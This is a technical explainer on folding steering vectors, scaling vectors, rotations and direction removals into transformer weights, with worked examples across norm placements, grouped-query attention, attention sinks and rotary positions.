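During training, batch normalization computes the mean μ and variance τ² of each entry over a batch of examples and keeps running averages of them. At inference it uses the stored averages, so μ and τ² are constants. With a = g/√(τ² + ε), the operation is a ⊙ y + (β − a ⊙ μ). If y = Wx + b, it folds into the preceding layer, whose weights become diag(a)W and whose bias becomes a ⊙ (b − μ) + β.

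At inference, adding a vector v before batch normalization is the same as adding a ⊙ v after it, for every input, where a is the layer's fixed per-channel scale. If a = (0.1, 0.1), then v = (2, 0) shifts the outputs for both (3, 4) and (30, 40) by exactly (0.2, 0). Forward and backward folds are therefore both exact. In training mode, the equivalence fails because the network recomputes its statistics for each batch.

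### Where different models put their norms

Whether a bias on the down projection is equivalent to a constant added to the residual stream depends on what lies between the projection and the stream. In what follows, F is a branch, N is a normalization on its input, and P is a normalization on its output.

| Placement | Examples | Stream after the branch | Where v, added after the branch, can go |
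|---|---|---|---|
| Input only (pre-norm) | GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA, Qwen3 | h + F(N(h)) | Bias of the output or down projection |
| Input and output | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 | h + P(F(N(h))) | No existing parameter |
| Output only | OLMo 2 | h + P(F(h)) | No existing parameter |
| After the addition (post-norm) | Early transformers | N(h + F(h)) | The norm's own shift β |

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) calls pre-norm the default in modern language models. It also describes hybrids such as Mix-LN, which uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones, so the correct fold can differ between blocks within a model. Designs with output norms remain in use. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) lists both pre-norm and post-norm with RMSNorm, and *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes an RMSNorm between the MLP's output and the residual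 addition in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

Suppose a model has an output norm with a gain of 1, and its down projection produces (3, 4) for one token and (30, 40) for another. An engineer who wants to move the stream by (2, 0) stores that vector as the down projection's bias. The stream instead moves by (0.256, −0.248) for the first token and (0.035, −0.027) for the second, as in the first table.

A larger bias doesn't solve the problem, because the output norm fixes the length of whatever the branch adds, apart from scaling by the gain. With a bias of (2000, 0), the branch adds almost exactly (1.414, 0) for both tokens, and what it computed from the text is lost. The gain can reduce the effect further. In the OLMo 2 layers that *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation* edits, it lies between 0.25 and 0.39.

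Adding a true constant to the stream in Gemma or OLMo 2 requires a new shift parameter after the output norm and code that uses it. An ordinary checkpoint has no place for this parameter. The exception is a vector added at the start of the stream, which can go into the embedding table.

OLMo 2 does allow a partial forward fold. Its branches read the stream without an input norm, so adding Wv to the bias of every layer that reads the stream in later blocks makes those layers produce the same outputs as if the stream contained v. The fold fails only at the final norm before the output, which still receives the stream without v.

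The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a further complication. The model divides the sum of all branch outputs so far by the square root of their number, to keep the stream from growing. After n branches, the stream is √((n − 1)/n) times its previous value plus 1/√n times the newest output. Moving the stream by v at that point requires adding √n·v to the branch's output, after any output norm. Every later step then shrinks v along with the rest of the stream.

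These differences can be hard to see in software. When *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reconstructed Gemma 2's residual stream by adding up the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, the median relative error was 0.94. Reading the values after the output norms reduced it to 8 × 10⁻⁸. The norms' names are also misleading, since `post_attention_layernorm` is an output norm in Gemma 2 but the MLP's input norm in Llama and Qwen. The paper recognises the Gemma layout by checking for norms both before and after the feed-forward layer. That test would miss OLMo 2, which has only the norm after the layer, so it is better to check for that norm alone.

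The output norm matters only if the original edit came after it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for Gemma 3 12B and added them to the MLP's output before the output norm. A bias on the down projection is added at the same point, so the norm doesn't prevent folding these vectors, although they act only on selected tokens, which is a separate obstacle. In general, the bias should go on the same side of the norm as the original edit.

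### One norm in Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Whether a vector is added before or after the norm also affects what training can achieve. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (revised February 2026) follows up the work on bias-only adaptation by training one vector at a time. Each run adds a vector, initially zero, to the residual stream at the end of one layer and freezes everything else. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the vector on mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. The main model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

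The score is mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. The model samples its answers, and the paper averages over three evaluation seeds.

| What was trained | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 22 | 35.5% |
| Vector at layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Vector at layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Vector at layer 25 | 38.2% |
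| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| All weights | 43.8% |

Layers 0 to 22 all reached between 35% and 40%, so the drop at layers 23 and 24 is unusual. The drop is far larger than the variation between seeds, which is about 2 points for those layers. When the model always picks its most likely token, the drop is smaller but still present, with 31.4% at layer 23 and 33.4% at layer 24, against 40.8% at layer 25. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no such drop, with 21.1%, 21.4% and 21.9% at layers 23, 24 and 25.

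To find the cause, the researchers trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Placing the vector just after layer 25's input norm largely closed the gap. They concluded that this norm limits the steering vector's effect.

The experiment shows where the problem occurs but not why. Shrinkage alone cannot explain it, because a vector added at the end of layer 24 also travels along the skip connection and reaches the end of layer 25 at full size. If layer 25's norms had only shrunk v until it had almost no effect on the layer's branches, the vector could have worked as well as one added at layer 25 itself. More likely, the norm turned v into a shift that harmed layer 25's attention or made v hard to train. Large differences between the entries of a learned gain could cause this by amplifying some parts of v and suppressing others. The paper does not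 test these explanations separately.

A vector added at either position can be folded exactly, but the two edits are different and change different parameters. Folding a vector added at the end of layer 24 requires a new bias on that layer's down projection, since Qwen2.5 has none there. A vector v added after layer 25's input norm adds W_q v, W_k v and W_v v to the query, key and value biases, which Qwen2.5 already has. The second edit is easier to store, and in this case it also worked much better. But a vector trained at the first position can't be moved to the second, because the norm between them rescales each token differently.

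### Longer hidden states weaken a fixed vector

The shift after a norm is proportional to 1/σ, so a vector of fixed length has less effect where hidden states are longer. In most transformers, hidden states get much longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If each of L branches adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so its length is about √L. Another vector of length 1 would then make little difference, so the next branch has to add a vector of length about √L to have a comparable effect, which makes the stream grow even faster.

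*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that each branch takes the stream as its input, so its output tends to point partly in the stream's direction, which also adds to the growth of the stream's norm.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) measured mean hidden-state lengths of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31 in Llama-3.2-1B. The model has 16 blocks, so each attention and MLP branch presumably counts as a separate layer. The increase is about a hundredfold, or 16% per layer. A steering vector of length 10 would be longer than the average hidden state at layer 0 but about 1% as long as the average at layer 31.

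The norms' learned gains have little effect on this. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined 16 language models and found that these gains grow with depth, especially in front of the MLP. A larger gain enlarges both the shift that v causes and the token's own normalized vector, so v's share of what the reading layer receives stays about the same.

A vector stored in an early layer's bias likewise makes up a smaller share of the residual stream as later branches add their outputs, so its direct effect on late layers is small.

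One remedy is to measure the mean length of hidden states at each layer on a few prompts and scale the steering vector in proportion. The strength is then a fixed number for each layer, so the vector can still be folded into the model. This evens out the effect between layers but not between tokens. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth*, the branches of a pre-norm model have the same limit because a layer can match the stream's length only on average. Its output is too small for tokens with unusually long hidden states and too large for tokens with unusually short ones. Scaling the steering vector in proportion to the length of each token's hidden state would fix this for steering, but the edit would no longer be constant.

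The first token of a text is the extreme case, because in many models a few entries of its hidden state become enormous. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work that found these "massive activations" can be more than 3,000 times the mean. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries of size 1, and one of them rises to 3,000. The root mean square of the hidden state goes from 1 to about 47, so v shifts this token about 1/47 as much as an ordinary one.

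A producing-layer fold reproduces this weak effect exactly, because the first token still passes through the same norm. A forward fold would give the first token the same shift as every other token, which in this example is about 47 times too large for the first token. That error could spread, because later tokens often attend strongly to the first one.

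## Turning a scaling vector into rescaled weights

### Rows and columns

For a scaling vector s, the matrix A in the affine rule is diag(s), which has s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the hidden state is the output of a producing layer, then

s ⊙ (Wx + b) = (diag(s)W)x + s ⊙ b

and the fold multiplies row i of W, and entry i of the bias, by sᵢ. If the hidden state is instead the input of a reading layer, then

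W(s ⊙ x) + b = (W diag(s))x + b

and the fold multiplies column j of W by sⱼ. The bias stays as it was, because the layer adds it after the scaling has taken effect.

Let W have rows (1, 3) and (2, −1), with b = (1, 4), s = (2, 0.5) and input x = (2, 1). The layer's output is (6, 7), and scaling it gives (12, 3.5). The folded layer has rows (2, 6) and (1, −0.5) and bias (2, 2), and it also outputs (12, 3.5). Rescaling the rows but not the bias incorrectly gives (11, 5.5). Scaling the input instead turns x into (4, 0.5), and the original layer then outputs (6.5, 11.5). The folded layer for this case has rows (2, 1.5) and (4, −0.5), keeps the bias (1, 4), and gives the same output from the unscaled x.

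A layer can absorb an input scale t and an output scale s at the same time. The weight in row i and column j becomes sᵢWᵢⱼtⱼ, the formula Lafond and colleagues used to rescale layers during training.

A scaling vector is easier to store than an added one because it only changes numbers already in the model file, so it can be folded into the many models without biases. But it can only stretch, shrink or flip what the layer already computes. In their atlas of fine-tuning methods, Li and colleagues note that zeros in W stay zero and that each rescaled row stays on the same line through the origin.

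Although a scaling vector has few parameters, it can produce a high-rank change to the weights. *Closed-form merging of parameter-efficient modules for Federated Continual Learning* (2024) writes a learned scaling as the original matrix plus a difference, diag(s − 1)W in the notation used here. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the rank of this difference is the number of entries of s that are not 1. Training 4,096 numbers can therefore produce a weight change of rank 4,096.

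### Scaling and shifting together

If an edit scales the output by γ and then adds β, both parts fold into the producing layer:

γ ⊙ (Wx + b) + β = (diag(γ)W)x + (γ ⊙ b + β)

The stored bias depends on whether the edit scales or adds β first. If it adds β first, the bias becomes γ ⊙ (b + β). For the example layer, with γ = (2, 0.5) and β = (1, 2), scaling first gives an output of (13, 5.5) and a stored bias of (3, 4), while adding first gives (14, 4.5) and (4, 3). Adding β before scaling is the same as adding γ ⊙ β after scaling. Converting a vector added after scaling into one added before requires dividing it by γ, which fails wherever γ has a zero.

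In *Scaling & Shifting Your Features*, Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a fine-tuning method called SSF on this formula. They froze a vision transformer, whose tokens are pieces of an image, and trained a scale and a shift after each of its operations, such as attention, the MLP and LayerNorm. They then merged each scale and shift into the preceding layer. With about 0.3 million trained parameters in a model of 86 million, SSF reached 90.72% accuracy on a group of five fine-grained image datasets, compared with 88.54% for full fine-tuning. On VTAB-1k, a benchmark of varied image tasks, it reached 73.10%, against 65.57% for full fine-tuning.

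Lian and colleagues kept γ and β independent of the input because, they argued, a network that computed them from each image would probably need a nonlinear function, which would prevent the merge. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Pre-trained Model via Moment Probing*, objected that fixed vectors ignore the input. They computed the scale and shift with a small ReLU network, which has to keep running at inference. Their full method scored 83.62% on ImageNet, against 83.10% for SSF, but it also used a richer final classifier, so the gain may not come from the input-dependent scaling.

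Folding removes SSF's extra operations only once training is over. In the same comparison, SSF took 187 milliseconds per training batch and used 13.78 GB of memory, while full fine-tuning took 157 milliseconds and used 11.92 GB.

### The three vectors of IA3

The best-known method that only scales is IA3, which Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, designed for adapting a language model with a few dozen examples. They froze the model and trained three vectors per block, all starting at one so that the model initially behaved as before. (Blocks that attend to a separate encoder have an additional pair of vectors for that attention.)

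| Vector | What it scales | Matrix that absorbs it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_k | Keys | Key projection | Rows, and any bias |
| l_v | Values | Value projection | Rows, and any bias |
| l_ff | The MLP's inner activations, after φ | Down projection | Columns only |

In models that rotate keys according to their position, the first row of the table holds if the scaling comes before the rotation.

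Liu and colleagues state that all three vectors can go permanently into the weights, at no extra cost in computation, because each multiplication happens next to a matrix multiplication. They give the identity l ⊙ Wx = (l ⊙ W)x. That identity covers the keys and values, but l_ff comes after a nonlinear function and so can't go into the preceding matrix in this way. It needs the column version,

W_down(l_ff ⊙ a) = (W_down diag(l_ff))a

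where a is the inner activation. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of fine-tuning methods, probably overlooked this when it described l_ff as the one vector that leaves an overhead. Li and colleagues confirm that the down projection absorbs l_ff whatever φ is.

Liu and colleagues compared IA3's small scaling vectors with nine other lightweight methods, including BitFit, which trains only biases. On T0-3B, a model with three billion parameters, only IA3 beat full fine-tuning. On the 11-billion-parameter T0, a recipe built on IA3 averaged 72.4% on tasks the model had not seen in training. GPT-3, which is 16 times larger and was given examples in its prompt, averaged 66.6%. All these models are from 2022 or earlier.

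Liu and colleagues recommend merging only for a model that will serve a single task. If the vectors stay separate, one batch can contain examples from different tasks, each multiplied by its own task's vectors. Separate vectors also take up much less storage when there are many tasks. One set for T0 takes up 4.2 MB, so vectors for 10,000 tasks need about as much disk space as a single 41.5 GB checkpoint, while merging would produce 10,000 such checkpoints.

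### Scaling one attention head

Suppose an edit multiplies the result z_h of one attention head by a vector s_h, or by a single number to make the whole head stronger or weaker. As with an offset on a head, only that head's columns of the output projection matter:

W_O^h (s_h ⊙ z_h) = (W_O^h diag(s_h)) z_h

A scale of zero sets those columns to zero, which removes the head.

In the original form of attention, where every head has its own values, the value projection offers another place for the scale. A head's result is a weighted average Σ aⱼvⱼ of value vectors, and the weights aⱼ depend only on queries and keys. Therefore

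s_h ⊙ Σ aⱼvⱼ = Σ aⱼ(s_h ⊙ vⱼ)

and an engineer can scale the rows of the value projection that belong to head h, along with their biases.

This alternative fails in most current models. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, as the predominant design in modern language models. Each query head still has its own part of the output projection (*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, 2026). Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 value heads, each 128 entries wide. Counting from zero, query head 5 shares value head 1 with heads 4, 6 and 7. Halving columns 640 to 767 of o_proj halves head 5's output alone, whereas halving value head 1's rows in v_proj would halve the outputs of all four heads.

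Suppose heads A and B share values that are single numbers, 2 for one token and 6 for another. A weights the tokens equally and gets 4. B gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and gets 5. If the output projection simply adds the two results, the branch outputs 9. Doubling A's result should give 8 + 5 = 13. Doubling A's column of the output projection gives 13, but doubling the shared value projection wrongly doubles B's result too and gives 18.

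The value projection can hold the scale if every query head in the group needs the same one. Otherwise, the output projection has to undo its effect on the other heads. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of compensation to make values easier to store at low precision. The method can multiply a value head by any invertible matrix, and it puts the inverse into the output projection once for each query head in the group. Steering doesn't need this, because the output projection can hold the whole edit.

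With grouped-query attention, IA3's l_v scales the shared values before the query heads use them, so it still folds into the value projection.

### Scaling the whole residual stream

An edit that scales only a branch's output m, so that the residual stream becomes h + s ⊙ m, folds into the rows of the output or down projection. In models such as Gemma 3, where a norm follows the projection, s goes into that norm's gain instead.

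Scaling the stream after the branch has added its output is a different edit. Rescaling the down projection doesn't achieve it, because the skip connection carries h into the sum unscaled and has no weights to change. With stream h = (3, 4), branch output m = (1, −2) and scaling vector s = (2, 1), the result should be s ⊙ (h + m) = (8, 2), but rescaling the down projection gives h + s ⊙ m = (5, 2).

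An engineer can avoid changing the skip connection when a hook multiplies every entry of the stream by the same positive number c after some block. Instead of scaling the stream, the folded model divides the output of every later branch by c. Its stream is then 1/c times the hooked model's, and RMSNorm and LayerNorm remove this difference.

To prove this, write H for the hooked model's stream and h̃ for the folded model's. Right after the edit, H = ch̃. Suppose this also holds at the input of some later branch F. Leaving out the norm's tiny constant, N(ch̃) = N(h̃), so F receives the same vector in both models and computes the same output f. The hooked model's stream becomes

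H + f = ch̃ + f = c(h̃ + f/c)

The folded model adds f/c, so its stream becomes h̃ + f/c, and H = ch̃ still holds after this branch and every later one. The final norm removes c, so the two models give the same logits. In an ordinary pre-norm model, the fold divides the weights and biases of o_proj and down_proj by c in all later blocks. For example, doubling the stream has the same effect on the logits as halving everything the later blocks add to it.

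The norm's constant ε makes a small difference. With it,

N(ch̃) = ch̃/√(c²σ² + ε) = h̃/√(σ² + ε/c²)

where σ is the root mean square of h̃. The fold becomes exact if the engineer also changes ε to ε/c² in every later norm. Leaving ε unchanged usually does little harm. For c = 2, ε = 10⁻⁵ and σ = 1, the normalized vector is off by about four parts in a million. For a much smaller hidden state with σ = 0.01, though, the error is 3.6%.

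The compensation also works when c differs from token to token, although the edit is then no longer constant. Van Breugel and colleagues divide each token's stream by its size and scale the branch outputs to match. The final RMSNorm then removes the factor. They apply the per-token factor before the down projection, which works because c(Wm) = W(cm) when the layer has no bias. They found no modern language model with biases on its output or down projections. A steering vector stored as such a bias would break the method, since c(Wm + b) is not W(cm) + b.

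### Why unequal scales fail

The proof for a single number c suggests a general recipe. Suppose a hook replaces h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and suppose some fixed matrix B satisfies

N(Ah) = B N(h) for every h

The folded model can then keep its stream unchanged. Later reading layers use WB instead of W, as does the output matrix that produces the logits. Later output and down projections use A⁻¹W for their weights and A⁻¹b for their biases. For A = cI with c positive, B is the identity. N here means only division by the root mean square, so the norm's gain has to move into the reading weights first.

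For unequal scales there is no such B. The table uses s = (2, 1).

| h | N(h) | N(s ⊙ h) | Factor on each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.265, 0.632) | 1.265 and 0.632 |
| (1, 3) | (0.447, 1.342) | (0.784, 1.177) | 1.754 and 0.877 |
| (3, 1) | (1.342, 0.447) | (1.395, 0.232) | 1.040 and 0.520 |

The first factor is always twice the second, as it should be, but both change with h, and a reading layer can only multiply its columns by fixed numbers.

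The condition holds exactly when A is a nonzero number times an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or a reflection. N divides h by its length, apart from a constant, so the condition becomes λ(h)Ah = Bh, where λ(h) = ‖h‖/‖Ah‖. Multiplying by A⁻¹ gives A⁻¹Bh = λ(h)h for every h. Every vector is therefore an eigenvector of A⁻¹B, so A⁻¹B must be a multiple of the identity. Then λ(h) is the same for all h, which means that A changes the length of every vector by the same factor. A diagonal matrix meets this condition only if its diagonal entries all have the same absolute value.

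That rules out folding an unequal scale past the norm by adjusting the neighbouring weights. Li and colleagues leave open whether an entirely different set of network weights could reproduce an edit that their local rules cannot merge.

An approximate fold may still be good enough. Its only error is in one number per token at each norm, the ratio RMS(h)/RMS(s ⊙ h), which an engineer can replace with its average over some sample text. If s doubles one of 4,096 entries of similar size, the root mean square rises by only 0.04%, and the approximation is excellent. But many models produce a few enormous entries on the first token. If s doubles one of those, the root mean square of that token's vector almost doubles while that of other tokens hardly changes, so no single average suits both the first token and the rest.

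*LATMiX* (2026), a method for running models at low precision, learns transformations of the residual stream that need not be orthogonal and folds them into the neighbouring linear layers. This is consistent with the argument above, because the method relies on training to account for RMSNorm. Training can make the errors small, but it doesn't guarantee that the transformations leave the model's output unchanged for every input.

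### Rotating the stream

An orthogonal matrix Q leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so N(Qh) = QN(h). In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) used this to prove that one can rotate the entire residual stream without changing a model's output. In column notation, the embedding vectors e become Qe, every reading layer's W becomes WQᵀ, every output and down projection becomes QW with bias Qb, and the output matrix is multiplied on the right by Qᵀ. They wanted to shrink the model by finding coordinates in which some directions of the stream matter little enough to delete.

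*QuaRot* (2024) notes that the theorem assumes the norm's gain has already moved into the neighbouring weights. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), LayerNorm's mean subtraction treats the direction of the all-ones vector differently from the others, so an arbitrary rotation doesn't commute with LayerNorm. Rotations that leave the all-ones vector fixed still commute, but to handle arbitrary ones, Ashkboos and colleagues first convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm.

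Methods for low-precision inference now commonly rotate the stream. *LIRQuant* (2026), for example, keeps the whole stream in rotated form. The rotation cancels out in these methods, but a steering edit that rotates the stream after block l is meant to change the output, so the fold must not cancel it. Li and colleagues' recipe for pre-norm models with RMSNorm is to rotate the embedding table and everything that blocks 1 to l write to the stream, apply Qᵀ in those blocks' reading layers, and leave all later blocks unchanged. The early blocks then compute what they did before, but the later ones receive Qh, as they would with the hook.

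The recipe from the previous subsection, with A = B = Q, instead changes the output matrix and the blocks after block l, leaving the embeddings and the first l blocks unchanged. For an edit after block 4 of a 32-block model, the first method changes 4 blocks and this one changes 28. Each method changes only one of the embedding table and the output matrix, so a model that uses one table for both would need a separate copy.

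Both folds keep the stored stream in the same coordinates throughout the model. Ashkboos and colleagues used different coordinates for each block because the directions they could delete differed between blocks. This added a matrix to every skip connection, and the model must multiply by it at inference because no existing weight can absorb it.

### Removing a direction

Multiplying a hidden state by P = I − ddᵀ removes its component along the unit direction d. With a bias included, folding this edit into the producing layer gives

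P(Wx + b) = (W − d(dᵀW))x + (b − d(d · b))

The subtracted matrix d(dᵀW) is a column times a row, so this is a rank-one change to the weights. Let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), with no bias, and let d = (0.6, 0.8). Then dᵀW = (2, 3), and the new weights have rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). For x = (2, 1), the original layer gives (5, 5), whose component along d is 7. Removing 7d = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the new weights give the same output.

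Papers that treat hidden states as row vectors write the same edit differently. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from language models, gives it as W − (Wf)fᵀ for a unit direction f. In code that computes y = Wx, this formula removes f from the layer's input instead of its output. Applied to Llama-3-8B's down projection, it raises an error because the shapes of W and f don't match. The attention output projection is square, so the same code would run there and make the wrong edit without raising an error.

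Some methods remove several directions at once. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps a chosen subspace and removes the rest with a projection matrix P = UUᵀ, which satisfies P² = P. If the removed subspace has k dimensions, the weight change has rank at most k.

For the residual stream, the relevant edit removes d from the token's embedding and again after every branch. It folds exactly, even though P is not orthogonal and the skip connection has no weights. Once d is gone from h, we have Ph = h, and so

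P(h + m) = h + Pm

The vector on the skip connection needs no further change, so only the branch's output needs the projection P. The engineer therefore removes d from the embedding table, from any table of position vectors, and from the weights and biases of every output and down projection. Missing one of these would let d back into the stream. The argument relies on the fact that removing d twice is the same as removing it once (P² = P). It doesn't extend to scaling, because multiplying by 2 at every layer keeps changing the vector.

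Removing d at a single layer is harder to fold, because the skip connection carries forward what the embedding and all earlier branches wrote along d. Deleting that component from their outputs would also remove it from the inputs to earlier blocks, which could still use it in the hooked model. Partial removal, h − αd(d · h) with α between 0 and 1, has the same problem because it scales the component along d differently from the rest of h. Setting α = 2 works even at a single layer of a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, because it flips the sign of the component along d, and this reflection is orthogonal.

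Removing a direction d takes more care than adding a vector when the model shares one table between input and output. Removing d from the shared table lowers each token's logit by (d · e_t)(d · u), where e_t is the token's row and u is the final hidden state after normalization. This amount differs between tokens, so softmax doesn't cancel it. The change is zero if d · u = 0, which holds when the final RMSNorm has equal gains. Unequal gains can reintroduce a component along d, in which case the model needs separate input and output tables.

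Gemma-type models apply a norm after each branch, and its gain g can bring d back after the down projection has removed it. An engineer can keep d out of the stream by removing the direction of g ⊙ d, rather than d, from the projection's output, since d · (g ⊙ n) = (g ⊙ d) · n for any normalized vector n. This also changes other components of the output, so the result differs from the hook's.

Deleting a direction completely may not be the best way to hide a concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state, and derives the smallest edit that achieves this. For a concept with two classes, the edit has the form

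h → h − u(w · (h − μ))

where μ is the average hidden state and w · u = 1. It resets the component that w measures to its average value instead of to zero. The vectors u and w generally differ, because the method takes into account how the entries of h vary together. Folding it into a producing layer changes the weights to W − u(wᵀW) and the bias to b − u(w · (b − μ)), so a layer without a bias needs a new one.

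Using the same u, w and μ at every point on the stream would avoid that need. The embedding table can hold the constant part, and each later projection only has to remove u(w · m) from its output m. LEACE's concept scrubbing procedure fits a new eraser at each layer in turn. If those erasers acted on the stream, the skip connection would carry a vector that the previous eraser had changed but the next one had not, and the fold would fail. An eraser that acts after a norm, where its output goes only to linear layers, folds into those layers by the ordinary affine rule.

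## Constant vectors inside attention

If a constant vector v is added after the attention branch's norm, an engineer can store it exactly as three biases: W_q v for the queries, W_k v for the keys and W_v v for the values. The value bias passes through attention unchanged, the key bias cancels out in models without rotary position encoding, and the query bias changes which tokens the model attends to. So an engineer can sometimes drop one of the biases or move it to another layer.

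Write c_q, c_k and c_v for the parts of these biases that belong to one head. When token i attends to token j, the score is qᵢ · kⱼ. Softmax turns the scores in token i's row into weights aⱼ, and the head returns Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is token j's value. (The formulas here leave out the fixed number by which attention divides every score.)

### Values

Softmax weights sum to one, so

Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + c_v) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + c_v Σ aⱼ = Σ aⱼvⱼ + c_v

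Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 10 and attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the head returns 5.8. Adding 3 to both values makes them 7 and 13, and the head returns 8.8. The result would also rise by 3 with any other attention weights.

A constant c_v added to the values leaves each head as a fixed offset, which can be folded into the output projection's bias, like the head offsets in Inference-Time Intervention. This adds Σ W_O^h c_v to the bias, summed over the query heads. With grouped-query attention, a shared c_v is counted once for each query head in its group. Editing only the values therefore has the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream after attention.

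### Learned sinks and gates

The proof fails in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, which lets the head pay no attention to any token. If sⱼ is the score of token j and b is the learned number, the weights are

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sₗ))

The extra term works like the score of an imaginary token, often called a sink, which takes part of the weight. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how gpt-oss then discards the sink's share without rescaling the other weights. The sink has no value vector either, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out, so nothing makes up for the missing weight. If the sink takes a share p, the head returns

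Σ aⱼvⱼ + (1 − p)c_v

and p varies from token to token. Say that a head can attend to two tokens and that b = 0. If both tokens score 0, each gets a weight of 1/3, and two thirds of c_v reaches the output. If both score 1.39, each gets about 4/9, and eight ninths of c_v reaches it.

The value projection's bias can still hold c_v exactly, because it is added before the attention weights are applied. Only moving c_v from there into the output projection fails. That move also fails for any value bias the model already has, so TransformerLens's default step of moving value biases into the output projection would not be exact with such a softmax. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a learned term in the softmax denominator.

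A gate on a head's output causes a similar problem. If the model multiplies the head's result z by a gate r that it computes from the current token, then r ⊙ (z + c_v) = r ⊙ z + r ⊙ c_v. The last term changes with the token, so the constant again has to stay in the value projection. If the gate's linear layer takes the same normalized vector as input, that layer needs a bias correction too.

### Keys without rotary positions

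Adding c_k to every key changes the score to

qᵢ · (kⱼ + c_k) = qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · c_k

The last term depends on the attending token but not on the token it attends to, so it adds the same number to every score in the row and does not change the softmax output. With q = (1, 2) and keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 1 and 2. Adding c_k = (3, −1) to both keys makes the scores 2 and 3, and the weights remain 0.27 and 0.73. An engineer can therefore leave out the key constant.

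Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* and tested it on two sizes each of RoBERTa and BART, language models without rotary positions. They replaced the key biases in every attention layer with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, and compared the models' final hidden states on 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning. No entry in these states changed by more than 0.0001 in RoBERTa-base or 0.00001 in the other three models. Namazifar et al. attribute these small differences to rounding in the softmax. When they changed the query or value biases instead, the largest changes were at least thousands of times bigger, reaching the order of 100.

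They also randomized one type of bias in models based on RoBERTa-large and then measured accuracy on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
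| MNLI | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| QQP | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% |

Namazifar and colleagues take the larger drops in the last column as evidence that value biases matter more than query biases. The test is a crude measure of importance, since a random value bias adds a large vector directly to the stream at every layer. The result for keys is much easier to interpret, because the theory predicts no change.

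The key bias also doesn't help in training. Namazifar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch and got a test loss of 2.9250 without key biases and 2.9251 with them. They also tuned BART-large on a summarization task with BitFit, which trains only the biases. It did equally well when they froze the key biases, which left 11% fewer parameters to train.

A learned sink prevents the cancellation, because the key constant changes the scores of real tokens but not the sink's. In the two-token example, a key constant that adds 1.39 to both scores cuts the sink's share from 1/3 to 1/9. Adding the same amount to the sink's score would restore its share, as *Heads of Security* notes for a shift common to all real tokens. But the amount here is qᵢ · c_k, which varies with the query, and the sink's stored score is a single number, so the key constant has to stay in the key projection's bias.

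### Keys with rotary positions

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each head's queries and keys into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed. The score between a query at position i and a key at position j becomes

qᵢᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ kⱼ

where Rⱼ₋ᵢ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives this in a few lines: the query contributes Rᵢᵀ, the key contributes Rⱼ, and the product of the two is Rⱼ₋ᵢ. Biases on the projections rotate along with everything else, as the formulas in *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) show.

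A constant on the keys now adds qᵢᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ c_k, which differs between tokens in the same row, so softmax no longer cancels it and the engineer can't leave the key bias out. For example, if a single pair of coordinates turns by 90° per position, with q = (1, 0) and c_k = (2, 0), the constant adds 2 to the token's score with itself, 0 to its score with the previous token, and −2 to its score with the one before that. The fold is still exact because the rotation comes after the key projection and rotates a stored bias in the same way as a constant added by a hook.

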